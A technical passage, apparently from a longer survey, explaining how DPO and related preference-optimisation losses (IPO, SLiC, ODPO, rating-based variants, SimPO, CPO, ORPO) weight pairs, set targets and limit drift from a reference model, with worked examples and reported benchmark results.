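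In practice one network has to fit all the pairs, so disagreement among raters about similar pairs can keep the ratios finite, somewhat as repeated votes on one pair would. How much this helps depends on how easily the network can memorise individual pairs. Other remedies soften the labels or replace the logistic loss.

### What β does

In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it converts changes in the log-ratio into log-odds of preference. At β = 0.1, h must rise by 10 for the predicted log-odds to rise by 1. *MixDPO* (2026) describes β as the sensitivity of people's choices to a difference in reward, which fits DPO if the reward is log(π / π_ref) without the factor β. This agrees with β's role as a penalty weight, because if choices are very sensitive, a small change in the policy is enough to account for a 75% majority. A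 larger β therefore keeps the fitted policy closer to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The target ratio of 29,500 applies to whole responses, so the change to each token can be small. If A and B each have 100 tokens and the change is spread evenly, an h of 10.99 requires each of A's tokens to become about 5.6% more probable and each of B's about 5.3% less probable. If they each have five tokens, the same target requires each of A's tokens to become three times as probable and each of B's a third as probable, which is impossible for any token of A that already has a probability above one third.

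A small β also magnifies errors in the data. If an error raises p from 0.75 to 0.80, the odds rise from 3 to 4. This multiplies the target ratio by 4/3 at β = 1, but by (4/3)^10, or about 18, at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which lowering β generally improved performance, but at very low values models gave a few tokens drastically different probabilities and their performance collapsed.

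*MixDPO* points out that a single β for the whole dataset also treats every annotation as equally decisive, even though some choices are close and others are obvious. Xiao and colleagues review alternatives including β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch according to the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, and ε-DPO, which adjusts it for each pair.

### What the reference model does

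The target ratio of A to B is the reference model's ratio times a multiplier set by the judges' votes. If the votes are evenly split, the multiplier is 1 and the target equals the reference ratio. If the reference model were a thousand times as likely to generate B as A, a three-to-one vote for A at β = 1 would set the target at 0.003. The fully trained policy would still generate B about 333 times as often as A, even though the labels for the pair would be the same as in the example, where the target is 1.5. DPO thus carries the reference model's probabilities into the target whether or not they reflect quality.

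The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model. At that point h is 0 and the loss is 0.693 for every pair, even those where the rejected response is much more probable. From then on, the loss depends on how far the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has moved from its starting value.

Some methods update the reference model during training. TR-DPO, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, either blends the current policy into the reference model or periodically replaces the reference model with the policy. With replacement, if each round of training runs to the minimum on the same labels, the target ratio of A to B is multiplied by the same factor every round. At β = 1 that factor is 3, so the ratio goes from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first round, 4.5 in the second and 13.5 in the third. Two rounds give the same ratio as one round at β = 0.5, and three give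 the same ratio as one at β = 1/3, so the ratio no longer has a fixed limit.

### Why β limits drift only through the fitted ratios

In RLHF, the policy generates responses during training, and the penalty applies to those responses. The formula for π* also limits how far it can drift from the reference model. The logarithm of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, divided by β, so the KL divergence cannot either. In the example, this limit is 2.20 at β = 1.

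The DPO loss uses the same β but contains no term for responses outside the dataset. If the data compare only A with B, three very different policies reach the same minimum at β = 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | A / B | Loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Best policy for the known rewards | 0.310 | 0.207 | 0.466 | 0.017 | 1.5 | 0.562 | 0.17 |
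| Gradient descent with separate logits | 0.354 | 0.236 | 0.307 | 0.102 | 1.5 | 0.562 | 0.09 |
| Almost always D | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 1.5 | 0.562 | 2.23 |

The last policy generates the bad response D 99% of the time, yet its loss on the pair is no higher than the best policy's. Its KL divergence is limited only because the reference model gives D a probability of 0.10. If D were gibberish with a reference probability of 10^−50, the divergence would be about 114.

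*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but doesn't keep each probability near its reference value. The paper makes the same criticism of identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a squared loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a three-response example to prove that, under IPO, a policy can fit the compared pair perfectly while its KL divergence from the reference model is unbounded.

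Lambert calls DPO's final KL distance "static" because the dataset and β determine where training ends, whereas online reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples and can adjust it during training. This description of DPO is accurate when the comparisons determine the whole policy. In the table they don't, so the same dataset and β are compatible with KL divergences of both 0.09 and 2.23.

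Training starts at the reference model, so it is unlikely to reach the policy that almost always produces D. If each response has its own logit, training on A and B doesn't change the logits of C and D, so it ends at the policy in the table's gradient descent row, where C and D have gained only about 2% each. But in a network with shared weights, each update for A and B also changes the probabilities of other responses, and the DPO loss has no term to correct those changes.

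## How logistic, hinge and squared losses weight each pair

DPO applies the function −log σ to βh, but other functions can take its place, and the choice determines which pairs a training step changes most. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO and several related methods into one formula:

L = average over pairs of f(βh)

Tang and colleagues derive this formula by treating reward modelling as a classification problem, in which a classifier has to pick the response that people prefer. A loss of 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. Statisticians minimise smoother functions instead, and Tang and colleagues turn each such function f into a preference loss by using βh as the classifier's score. They require f to slope downwards at zero, so that training begins by raising the ratio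 of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's.

### The slope as a weight

The corrected log-ratio h has the same gradient as the plain one. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

β f′(βh) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The bracket is the same for every loss in the family, so the losses differ only in the slope f′(βh). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the weight of each pair is −f′(βh). A positive weight raises the ratio, a weight of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative weight lowers it. Simply maximising the ratio corresponds to f(z) = −z, which gives every pair a weight of 1.

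For DPO, f(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^−z). Its derivative is −e^−z / (1 + e^−z) = −σ(−z), so the weight is σ(−βh) = 1 − σ(βh), which is the probability of the wrong order under the policy's implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues credit this per-pair weight with preventing collapse.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), is the older margin loss applied to βh. It gives a pair a weight of 1 while βh is below 1, and a weight of 0 after that. Tang and colleagues associate it with SLiC, a 2023 method whose original version also includes a supervised loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) describes SLiC as requiring log π(y_w | x) to exceed log π(y_l | x) by the same constant δ for every pair. That margin applies to the plain log-ratio, while the margin in Tang and colleagues' version applies to the corrected one.

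IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this squared loss:

L_IPO = average over pairs of (h − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ has the same role as β. The loss is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), and beyond that point training lowers the ratio again. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as (βh − 1/2)². This form is smallest at the same h when β = τ, and its weight is 1 − 2βh. The table compares the three weights at β = 0.1.

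| h | βh | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −3 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −9 |

At h = 20, the policy has multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by about 485 million, yet DPO still pushes the ratio up with about a quarter of the starting weight. The hinge loss stopped pushing it up at h = 10, and IPO pulls it back towards its value at h = 5. These constants differ between papers. For example, Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βh − 1)², which puts the minimum at h = 1/β rather than 1/(2β).

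DPO's shrinking weight makes h grow very slowly. For a single pair, with a separate logit for each response and a step size of 1, plain maximisation of the ratio raises h to 20 in 10 steps, 50 in 25 and 100 in 50. DPO at β = 0.1 takes about 420, 7,600 and 1.1 million steps to reach the same values. Part of the difference comes from the factor β in the gradient, which a higher learning rate would offset. The rest comes from the weight, which makes h grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

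The weight on pairs in the wrong order also matters, because some labels are mistakes. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) emphasises that DPO is sensitive to mislabelled pairs. If the rest of the data teach the policy to prefer the response that a mistaken label rejects, h becomes negative and DPO's weight rises towards 1. The squared loss is more sensitive to such mistakes because its weight has no upper limit. By contrast, the Savage loss on Tang and colleagues' list, 1/(1 + e^βh)², has a weight of 0.25 at h = 0 and at most 0.30, and its weight falls towards zero for pairs far out of order. Tang and colleagues note that it is robust to outliers. They also group it with the convex losses, but it isn't convex, because a convex loss's weight can't fall as pairs get further out of order.

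### Where each loss stops when judges disagree

If a share p of judges prefer A to B, the squared loss has its minimum at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), whereas DPO's target is log(p / (1 − p))/β. At β = τ = 0.1 the targets are:

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | anything from −10 to 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 10 | 4.9 |
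| 100% | no finite value | anything from 10 up | 5 |

The hinge loss sets the same target for a 51% majority as for a 99% one. The squared loss sets larger targets for larger majorities but compresses the differences between large ones, so the targets for 90% and 99% are less than one unit apart. Only the logistic loss recovers the odds of the vote, which helps if the Bradley–Terry model holds and each pair has many votes.

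### IPO's case against the logistic loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive both DPO and IPO from a more general objective. The policy writes a response y, a second response y′ comes from the distribution μ that generated the dataset, and training maximises

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising the probability of winning a comparison from 0.99 to 0.996 earns about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73. When judges are unanimous the reward becomes infinite, and no finite τ can make the KL penalty matter.

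Having few labels per pair can cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many responses in a large dataset appear only once, as the rejected response in a pair. DPO's loss keeps falling as their probability goes to zero, whatever probability the reference model gave them.

Standard RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so in principle it has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore never reaches the infinite scores that would fit unanimous labels exactly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise argues that removing the reward model removes a source of regularisation.

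IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward for a response is then its average probability of beating a response from μ, which can't exceed 1. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(P(y preferred to μ)/τ), so the target for h is the difference between the two responses' averages, divided by τ. The derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose μ generates two responses equally often and the first always beats the second. Counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win, the first wins three quarters of its comparisons on average and the second one quarter. The difference of 1/2 gives h = 1/(2τ). If the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.5, training moves the first to 0.993 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.51 for τ = 10. DPO would move it to 1 in all three cases.

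The averages also make IPO's target depend on which other responses are in the data. If half of μ's responses are gibberish that both of these responses always beat, the pair's average win rates become 7/8 and 5/8, and the target for h halves, even though people's preferences between the two haven't changed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study such effects because IPO's best policy is an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model.

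The experiments in the IPO paper involve no language models. In one, a policy with a separate logit for each of three responses learned from three comparisons, which preferred the first response to the second, the first to the third, and the second to the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO gave the first response a probability of essentially 1 at every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ increased. At τ = 1, IPO's target is h = 0.5 for every pair, but the three pairs can't all meet it because the value for the first and third responses must be the sum of the other two. Solving for the minimum of IPO's loss gives h = 0.67 for that pair and 0.33 for each of the others, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for the three responses.

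These tests confirm the mathematics in a case where the argument must hold, that of a policy with separate logits trained for thousands of steps on a few unanimous labels. A language model, however, has shared weights and usually sees each pair only a few times.

### Early stopping, label smoothing and shared parameters

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can limit overfitting, and experiments by Tang and colleagues show how much it can help. They trained summarisation models on human comparisons with six losses, including the logistic, hinge and squared losses. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and a separate preference model with 11 billion parameters judged the summaries every 2,000 steps. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, and all six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence.

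The logistic loss therefore did about as well as losses with a stopping point, provided that training ended at the right time. However, the same model was used to find the peak and to measure quality. A developer who has to decide when to end training with a less reliable judge might benefit more from a loss that stops by itself. In another test, PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared summaries for 2,000 posts. The losses again performed about equally, and β mattered more than the choice of loss.

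The best β does depend on the loss. In the first experiment the squared loss peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near 10, although another of the paper's analyses puts the logistic loss's best value near 1. Tang and colleagues explain the difference by approximating each loss near h = 0 as a linear term, which raises the ratio, plus a squared term, which holds it near the reference model's. For the logistic loss this gives

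0.693 − βh/2 + (βh)²/8

which is smallest at h = 2/β. The squared loss (βh − 1)² is smallest at h = 1/β, so the logistic loss needs twice the β for the same initial restraint. That is the right direction, but it doesn't account for a tenfold difference.

The squared term also differs from a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence has the same gradient as a squared penalty on responses from the current policy, whereas a preference loss applies its penalty to responses in the dataset. In their training runs, the KL divergence and the squared penalty on the dataset rose together while the policy was near the reference model. At small β, where the policy moved away quickly, the relationship became much weaker.

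Label smoothing changes the labels instead of the stopping time. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

With label smoothing, the weight becomes σ(−βh) − ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it is 0.40 at h = 0, 0.28 at h = 5, 0.02 at h = 20 and −0.09 at h = 50, changing sign at h = 22. The target for h is finite, as with IPO, but the pull back towards it never exceeds ε, while IPO's grows with the distance. Using a single ε of 0.1 assumes that every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, even the label on a sum that a program has checked. Neither the IPO paper nor Tang and colleagues' comparison includes a smoothed loss, so their results don't show whether smoothing would work as well as IPO.

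A third reply is that a real network uses the same parameters for all responses. For example, 100 pairs might each contrast a formal answer with a casual one and have a single label, which favours the formal answer in 80 of them. If the network can only adjust its general preference for formality, the same h applies to all 100 pairs, and the logistic loss is smallest at βh = log(80/20) = 1.39. This limit disappears if the network can memorise each pair.

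The IPO paper's policies have separate logits, so they can't be used to test whether sharing parameters helps. Tang and colleagues' models do share parameters, and DPO's results were close to IPO's, with only slightly more variation in KL divergence. Sharing may have helped, but the limited number of steps could explain the result equally well.

A comparison by Amini and colleagues shows that a loss that stops pushing each ratio at a set point doesn't necessarily keep the whole model near its reference. They used the film-review task on which Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO. With 10,000 pairs, SLiC with a margin of 1 ended at a KL divergence of 209 (90% interval 86 to 334), compared with 32 for DPO at β = 0.5. The two models had almost the same average reward, 0.85 for SLiC and 0.86 for DPO.

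### Offsets for larger differences in quality

The losses so far treat a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike if both have the same label. Amini and colleagues' method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), subtracts a quantity Δ that depends on the difference in quality:

L_ODPO = − average over pairs of log σ(βh − Δ)

Δ = α log(score(y_w) − score(y_l))

The scores come from a classifier or from human ratings, and α sets the strength of the offset. The weight is σ(Δ − βh), which falls to one half when βh = Δ rather than at the start of training. SimPO, which has no reference model, uses a fixed margin instead.

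Amini and colleagues describe the offset Δ as a gap that the preferred response's implicit reward has to exceed. The logarithm makes Δ negative for score differences below 1, which lowers the required gap for close pairs. With α = 1, the weight at h = 0 is g / (1 + g), where g is the score difference. In the film-review task, where scores run from 0 to 2, a pair with the maximum difference starts with a weight of 0.67, only a little above DPO's 0.50, while a pair with a difference of 0.1 starts at 0.09. Much of the method's effect in this task may come from giving near-ties less weight.

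For film reviews, Amini and colleagues trained models at 14 values of β, with two random seeds each, and looked for runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. All of these runs used ODPO when the training set had 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did when it had 7,500. In the comparison with SLiC, ODPO trained on 10,000 pairs had a reward of 0.89 and a KL divergence of 19, both better than DPO's. In a second task, they trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half while DPO barely reduced it, but the difference was smaller with 10,000.

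The summarisation results are weaker. The offsets came from human ratings on a seven-point scale, where a one-point difference gives Δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. GPT-4 compared summaries of 100 Reddit posts, and ODPO's win rate over DPO was 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

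Adding an offset Δ to the logistic loss doesn't fix the problem that IPO was designed to address. When the label is unanimous, −log σ(βh − Δ) keeps decreasing however large h gets. The offset only adds Δ/β to the values of h at which the weight fades.

### Losses that use rating gaps

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use ratings in three losses. Let g now be the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's. Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the rating, multiplied by β/β₁, to the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation then gives

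−log σ(βh − (β/β₁)g)

This is ODPO's loss with an offset proportional to the gap rather than to the gap's logarithm. Choosing a smaller β₁ means trusting the ratings more. Rating IPO (RIPO) makes the same change to the squared loss, giving (βh − (β/β₁)g − 1/2)², so the target becomes h = 1/(2β) + g/β₁.

The remaining loss, ML-RDPO, assumes that ratings equal the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V:

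−log σ(βh) + (g − βh)² / (2V)

The ML-RDPO loss, unlike the RDPO loss, has a finite minimum even when the label is unanimous, because the squared term pulls βh towards the rating gap g. At V = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a gap of 1 puts the minimum at βh = 1.003, so the label contributes almost nothing for a rated pair. For an unrated pair, ML-RDPO can drop the squared term and use the ordinary DPO loss.

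Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed. In known guarantees for methods that use only labels, the number of pairs required grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. The bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially with that range, provided that the noise assumption holds and the network can represent the best policy. Large reward gaps are hard to measure with labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 5 produces the expected label 99.3% of the time and a difference of 10 produces it 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart takes hundreds of labels, whereas a rating can show the difference at once.

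The researchers fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and test and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO had the highest in two, both on AlpacaEval. DPO and IPO, which use only the labels, did less well in all six. To get good results from IPO, the researchers had to divide log-probabilities by response length, raise β to 0.8 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of the usual value.

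When the two scores were swapped in 10% or 30% of the pairs to simulate bad ratings, RDPO's performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. ML-RDPO still outperformed DPO when half the pairs had no ratings. The advantage over DPO comes from the additional information in the ratings as well as from a different loss, so developers who have only binary labels would need to collect ratings to get it.

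## Ratios without a reference model

Most of the losses discussed so far subtract the reference model's log-ratio from the policy's. In 2024, several groups proposed losses that omit this subtraction and use only the policy's probabilities. The best known are SimPO (simple preference optimization), CPO (contrastive preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization).

Dropping the reference model saves some computation, because each pair then needs two log-probabilities instead of four. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs and found that SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO. They acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the reference model ran separately, so memory is a weak reason to prefer SimPO.

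Meng and colleagues' main argument is that DPO's training objective doesn't match how the model is used. DPO's implicit reward depends on π / π_ref, but the trained model generates text from π alone. They looked at training pairs for which a DPO model gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred response still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

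### An entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty

DPO's loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive a loss without a reference model by replacing that penalty with a bonus for entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and it is highest when all responses are equally probable. If α is the weight of the bonus, the same steps as in DPO's derivation give the best policy and the loss:

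π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

L = − average over pairs of log σ(α [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)])

This is DPO's loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. In the four-response example, where A, B, C and D scored 1.10, 0, 1.10 and −1.10, the best policy at α = 1 gives A and C a probability of 0.409 each, B 0.136 and D 0.045. The ratio of A's probability to B's is 3, equal to the judges' odds, whereas with DPO it was 1.5.

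For real text, this optimum would be useless. Nearly all of the about 10^470 possible 100-token sequences are gibberish, and good text could outweigh them only if its score were higher by about 1,000 times α. Training never gets near this optimum because it starts from a fluent model and changes it only through the pairs in the dataset.

The reference model also affects how training begins. DPO starts with h = 0 and a weight of 0.5 for every pair. Without the subtraction, each pair's starting weight depends on how probable the two responses already are, which depends heavily on their length.

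### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected response has 50 tokens with an average of −1.5. The total log-probabilities are −100 and −75, so the log-ratio is −25, even though the preferred response's average per token is higher by 0.5.

At β = 0.1, a loss on the summed log-probabilities gives this pair a weight of σ(2.5), or 0.92. If the judge had preferred the short response, the log-ratio would be +25 and the weight 0.08. The weight is therefore about twelve times as large when the longer response is preferred. To equalize the two totals without changing the rejected response's total, training would have to raise the probability of each token in the preferred response by about 28%.

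In DPO, the reference model removes most of this effect because length lowers the total log-probabilities under both models. If the reference model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −102 and −76, its log-ratio is −26, and h is +1.

SimPO instead divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, their models wrote long, repetitive answers. The model trained without it had learned to favour long responses. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for that model, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

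However, averaging doesn't fully match how models generate text. Meng and colleagues point out that the average is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search and options in multiple-choice tests, but ordinary sampling follows the product of the token probabilities. In the example, the model is e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely to sample that particular rejected response as the preferred one, even though the preferred one has the higher average. Averaging also has no basis in the entropy derivation. Çağatan and Akgün describe both length normalisation and SimPO's margin as practical additions made afterwards.

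### SimPO's fixed margin

SimPO's loss for a pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive margin, the same for every pair. If d is the preferred response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's, the loss is −log σ(βd − γ) and the pair's weight is σ(γ − βd). Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. This β looks much larger than DPO's usual 0.1, but it multiplies an average. For a 100-token response, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability by only 0.02.

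| d | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight at β = 2, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When the preferred response leads by γ/β, which is 0.5 in the table, the weight is still one half. The weight then fades gradually, as in DPO, and never reaches zero, so there is still no finite lead that minimizes the loss when the label is unanimous. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which studies confident false statements by language models, instead describes the push from the margin as lasting until the lead reaches γ/β.

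As Meng and colleagues raised the margin γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its answers first improved and then declined.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, interpret the margin as a substitute for the reference model. The expression βd − γ equals β(d − γ/β), and length-normalised DPO would subtract the reference model's value of d where SimPO subtracts γ/β. SimPO is therefore equivalent to length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the preferred response by γ/β per token in every pair. In support, they report that adding a margin to ordinary DPO, which already has a reference model, steadily lowered its performance.

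### CPO's imitation term

Haoran Xu and colleagues proposed CPO in 2024 for machine translation. Its loss combines a comparison of summed log-probabilities with imitation of the preferred response:

L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_w | x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the imitation term. Such terms can also stop the preferred response's probability from falling, and here the term determines the total probability of the two responses, which the comparison term does not. Suppose three in four judges prefer A to B and β = 1. The comparison term is smallest whenever A is three times as probable as B, however low their total probability. The imitation term is smallest when A has a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Because these probabilities are also in a three-to-one ratio, they minimize both terms at any positive λ.

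That policy never writes C or D. The imitation term rules out a policy that almost always writes the bad response D, but it also eliminates C, a good response that appeared in no comparison. A network with shared weights would not match this optimum exactly.

Because CPO doesn't normalise for length, long preferred responses get the extra weight described above. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

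### ORPO and the odds ratio

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to combine SFT and preference training in one stage, starting from a model that has had neither. It uses a length-normalised probability p(y | x), the exponential of the average log-probability per token. For the two responses in the length example, p is 0.37 and 0.22. The loss is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)] )

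odds(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

Hong and colleagues describe the odds ratio as how much more likely the model is to generate the preferred response. That description fits the ordinary ratio of probabilities. The odds ratio can be much larger:

| p(y_w) | p(y_l) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 | 2.03 |
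| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 and a probability of 0.6 to odds of 1.5, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. When both probabilities are small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the probability ratio. For whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny, the two ratios would be practically identical. The odds ratio makes a difference in ORPO only because ORPO uses per-token averages.

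The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of log p multiplied by 1/(1 − p). This factor grows with p, from 1.02 when p is 0.02 to 5 when p is 0.8, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when a response's likelihood is low. For a single-token response, it exactly cancels the factor 1 − p that normally shrinks the gradient as the token becomes certain. The only thing that still shrinks the comparison's gradient is the pair's weight, 1 / (1 + odds ratio), which falls as the odds of the preferred response rise relative to those of the rejected one.

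Zhao and colleagues show that when the two probabilities are close, the comparison in ORPO behaves like length-normalised DPO without a reference model, with 1/(1 − p(y_l | x)) in place of β. This value is 1.3 for the pair in the length example and 2.5 when p(y_l | x) is 0.6. ORPO therefore resembles SimPO with an added imitation term, no margin and a β that varies between pairs.

### What limits drift

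None of these losses penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Meng and colleagues say SimPO models stay close to it because of a small learning rate, a dataset that covers many subjects, and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small, but they measured it on the preferred responses of held-out pairs, so this measurement could miss drift in the text the model itself writes. They also warn that, in principle, a SimPO model could reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

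Çağatan and Akgün tested SimPO's sensitivity to the learning rate by training the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10^−6, which is known to work for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at all five margins from 0 to 2, driving the probabilities of the training responses extremely low. Larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10^−7, SimPO performed much better. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the pattern held across margins and agrees with Meng and colleagues' emphasis on small learning rates.

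They also suggest that when the preference pairs are fixed, a reference model may do little more than provide a margin. In a DPO run, the reference model's log-ratio stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like a fixed margin. But these values are batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. Unlike the fixed margin γ, a reference model can give easy and hard pairs different margins.

The entropy derivation offers no extra protection. Çağatan and Akgün found that reinforcement learning often became unstable with an entropy bonus but stayed stable with a KL penalty. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model and pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as responses become less probable.

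### The first results, in 2024

Hong and colleagues trained three models with ORPO on UltraFeedback. On the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B with ORPO won 81.3%, about the same as Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat version. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO, it produced output they could not evaluate. They count this in ORPO's favour, but unsuitable settings could explain it equally well, since developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

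Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods in four set-ups. In the two "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B themselves, then trained them on UltraFeedback's pairs. In the two "Instruct" set-ups, they started from the developers' chat models. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the chat model, and a reward model chose the best and worst to form a pair. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

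| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points, and CPO and ORPO trailed DPO in every set-up. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts that does not correct for answer length, CPO narrowly beat SimPO in one set-up, perhaps because its answers were longer.

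Length normalisation contributed more to SimPO's result than the margin did. With Mistral Base, removing normalisation lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, while removing the margin lowered it to 16.8%. With Mistral Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% without normalisation and to 30.9% without the margin.

Zhao and colleagues then combined several of these ideas in RainbowPO, which normalises for length, mixes the reference model with a margin and scales the loss differently for different prompts. It raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. Like the ORPO and SimPO results, this comparison comes from the paper that proposed the method.

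### Comparisons with equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compares eight methods tuned under one protocol. For each task, every method started from the same SFT model, and the search covered at least six values of β and three or four learning rates for most methods. The table covers the four methods that compare the two responses directly. "Best run" is the highest score in the search, and the maths scores are averages over six sets of problems.

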